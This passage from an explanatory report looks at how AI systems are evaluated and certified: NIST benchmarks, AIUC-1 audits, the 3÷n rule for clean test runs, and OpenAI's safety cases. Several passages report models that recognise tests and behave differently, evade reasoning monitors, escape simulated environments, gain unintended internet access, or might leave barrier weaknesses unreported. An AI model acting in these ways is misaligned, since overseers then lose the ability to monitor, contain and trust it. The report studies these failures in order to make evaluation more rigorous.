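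AITE has produced few findings so far because it launched with results from a single model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and datasets, and outside organisations can offer their own. The sepsis team's partner hospital could in principle supply a set of notes and learn how leading models perform on them, but NIST will accept only a few new tests in the first phase.

A good score on one of these tests would also be weak evidence of how well a system does a different job. NIST's *FAQs* caution users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and explain that a result is not an endorsement. If the repairs-tool vendor advertised its model as "NIST-tested" because of a good score on a genome test, the housing association could ignore that claim.

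Google DeepMind is trying another way to make benchmark results more credible. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments.

### Certificates for the system itself

Some certification schemes now include tests of the AI system. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind SOC 2, launched one with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the scheme combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance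 Certification*, 2026).

An AIUC-1 audit examines the AI system much more closely than an ISO/IEC 27001 audit does. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, says that an accredited auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC-1 calls for new technical tests at least every three months and a new certificate every year. Testing this often suits a model that changes every month far better than a yearly review of paperwork does.

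The first audit typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, which sells these audits. AIUC wrote the standard, and its staff also start by helping applicants find gaps in their policies, safeguards and tests, although a separate firm does the audit.

Nearly everyone involved gains when an agent passes. Accounting firms sell the audits, AIUC gets a potential insurance customer, and the vendor gets something to advertise. Insurance could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer that certifies bad agents will have to pay for the damage they do. But this incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk. It also applies only to harm that leads to a claim, and a tenant who spends an anxious night waiting for an engineer probably won't file one.

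The accounting firm KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for one of its own agents, which interviews staff about their expertise. According to CFO Dive, KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it does not eliminate risks. KPMG is also joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standard. Companies often help write the standards they have to meet, and they usually know the subject well, but a buyer should still ask for the test results. The most useful figure would be how many of the thousands of adversarial prompts succeeded.

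AI Verify is a free toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. It does not certify them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 and made the software open source in 2023. The toolkit produces a report that combines a process checklist with test results for fairness, robustness and explainability. There is no pass mark, and the company decides who sees the report. Google, IBM and Microsoft are among the leading members of the foundation that develops the toolkit, and AI companies benefit from low-cost tests with no pass mark. Buyers can also benefit if they make the report a condition of the contract and set their own pass mark.

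IEEE CertifAIEd leads to a certificate for an AI product. IEEE, an association of engineers, authorises assessors to judge products against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The assessors rely largely on evidence from the company, so a buyer may learn more from the certificate about the product's documentation than about its error rate. IEEE earns money from certification and from training the assessors.

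### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, and testers run *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 300 trials without a failure, and for "below 1 in 10,000" they need about 30,000. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so they would then need about 470 trials to support "below 1%".

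The sepsis model missed 57 of its 1,000 test cases, so this shortcut does not apply to its overall miss rate. A standard calculation gives an upper bound of about 7%, within the 10% the team allows.

The shortcut is more useful for failures the team hopes never to see. Suppose 40 of the test patients had septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, and the model flagged them all. The upper limit on its miss rate would be 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, so the team could not claim that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 such patients. To claim fewer than 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 such patients, all flagged by the model. A hospital that treated 200 a year would take 150 years to supply that many.

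Other rare failures, such as outputs that contain patients' names, are easier to test for. The team could have the model produce 30,000 outputs overnight and search them automatically for names. The result would be convincing if the outputs resembled those produced on the wards and the search could recognise misspelt names.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that NIST has issued guidance on making benchmark evaluations statistically sound. But a buyer can use the rule above without knowing much statistics. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is enough to show that a vendor with fifty clean tests cannot promise 99.9% reliability.

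### What breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will be used on. The sepsis team's notes all came from one hospital, so the 7% bound applies only to patients and doctors like the ones there. It is also a bound for all patients together, not for each group of patients. People on immune-suppressing drugs make up a tenth of the cases, so a random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them. Even if the system missed none of those 30, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of 10% in that group.

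The trials must also be independent. Testing the model on 300 notes about only 60 patients would give the team closer to 60 independent trials than 300, because a model that misses the signs in one note will often miss them in another note about the same patient.

Any change to the model, including a fix, can make old test results irrelevant. Suppose the model misses one case, the team adjusts it, and it then gets all 300 of the same notes right. That second run proves little, because the team has fitted the model to those notes. Using new notes each time helps, but a model that misses 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing any one test of 300. If the team tested twenty such models, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed. A buyer should ask how many tests a vendor ran before the one it advertises.

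The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. A system could pass 30,000 ordinary trials and still fail on a prompt that someone spent a week perfecting, and Vassilev's proof gives reason to expect that such prompts exist. For attacks, it is more useful to know how hard they were to find. In a questionnaire, NIST asked ARIA's red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. A vendor could easily report the same three figures.

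### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is in a test creates a similar problem. If it behaved well in every test it recognised but badly in 1% of real cases, even 30,000 such tests without a failure would not reveal the bad behaviour.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such signs do not prove that awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. They can also accompany bad behaviour, as they did with two newer models in Anthropic's reconstructions of its hacking incidents. A model could therefore behave better or worse in a test than in real use.

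Monitoring after release avoids part of this problem, because the model is then doing real work. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

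These findings matter most for capable AI agents that take many actions on their own, and much less for the sepsis model, which can only flag a patient or not. The repairs tool may run on a general-purpose model, but as long as it only ranks messages, the model has no separate test to recognise, because the association's weekly check uses real messages.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes the safety rules it has introduced since. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its models and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

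The reviews are evidence about process, but OpenAI also reports how some of its controls perform. It says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and that its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain models in training. A safety case can combine both kinds of evidence. If a model got through the barriers, the claim that they contain it would be false, even if every reviewer had signed the form.

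This is a clear improvement on a safety case that ends with a risk owner's signature. But OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough and uses its own models to test its barriers. If those models missed a weakness, or found one and did not report it, the results would look the same as if there were none.

Outsiders can check some of the claims about a released model by attacking it or measuring its errors on their own data, but they need OpenAI's permission to time a halt or attack the barriers around a research model. They can at least ask how many drills the 35-second figure comes from, because a system that fails about a quarter of the time could still pass ten drills in a row.

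Leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The value of that access depends on what the evaluators may do and publish. An evaluator who watches a drill the company scheduled learns less than one who can order a halt without warning and publish how long it took.
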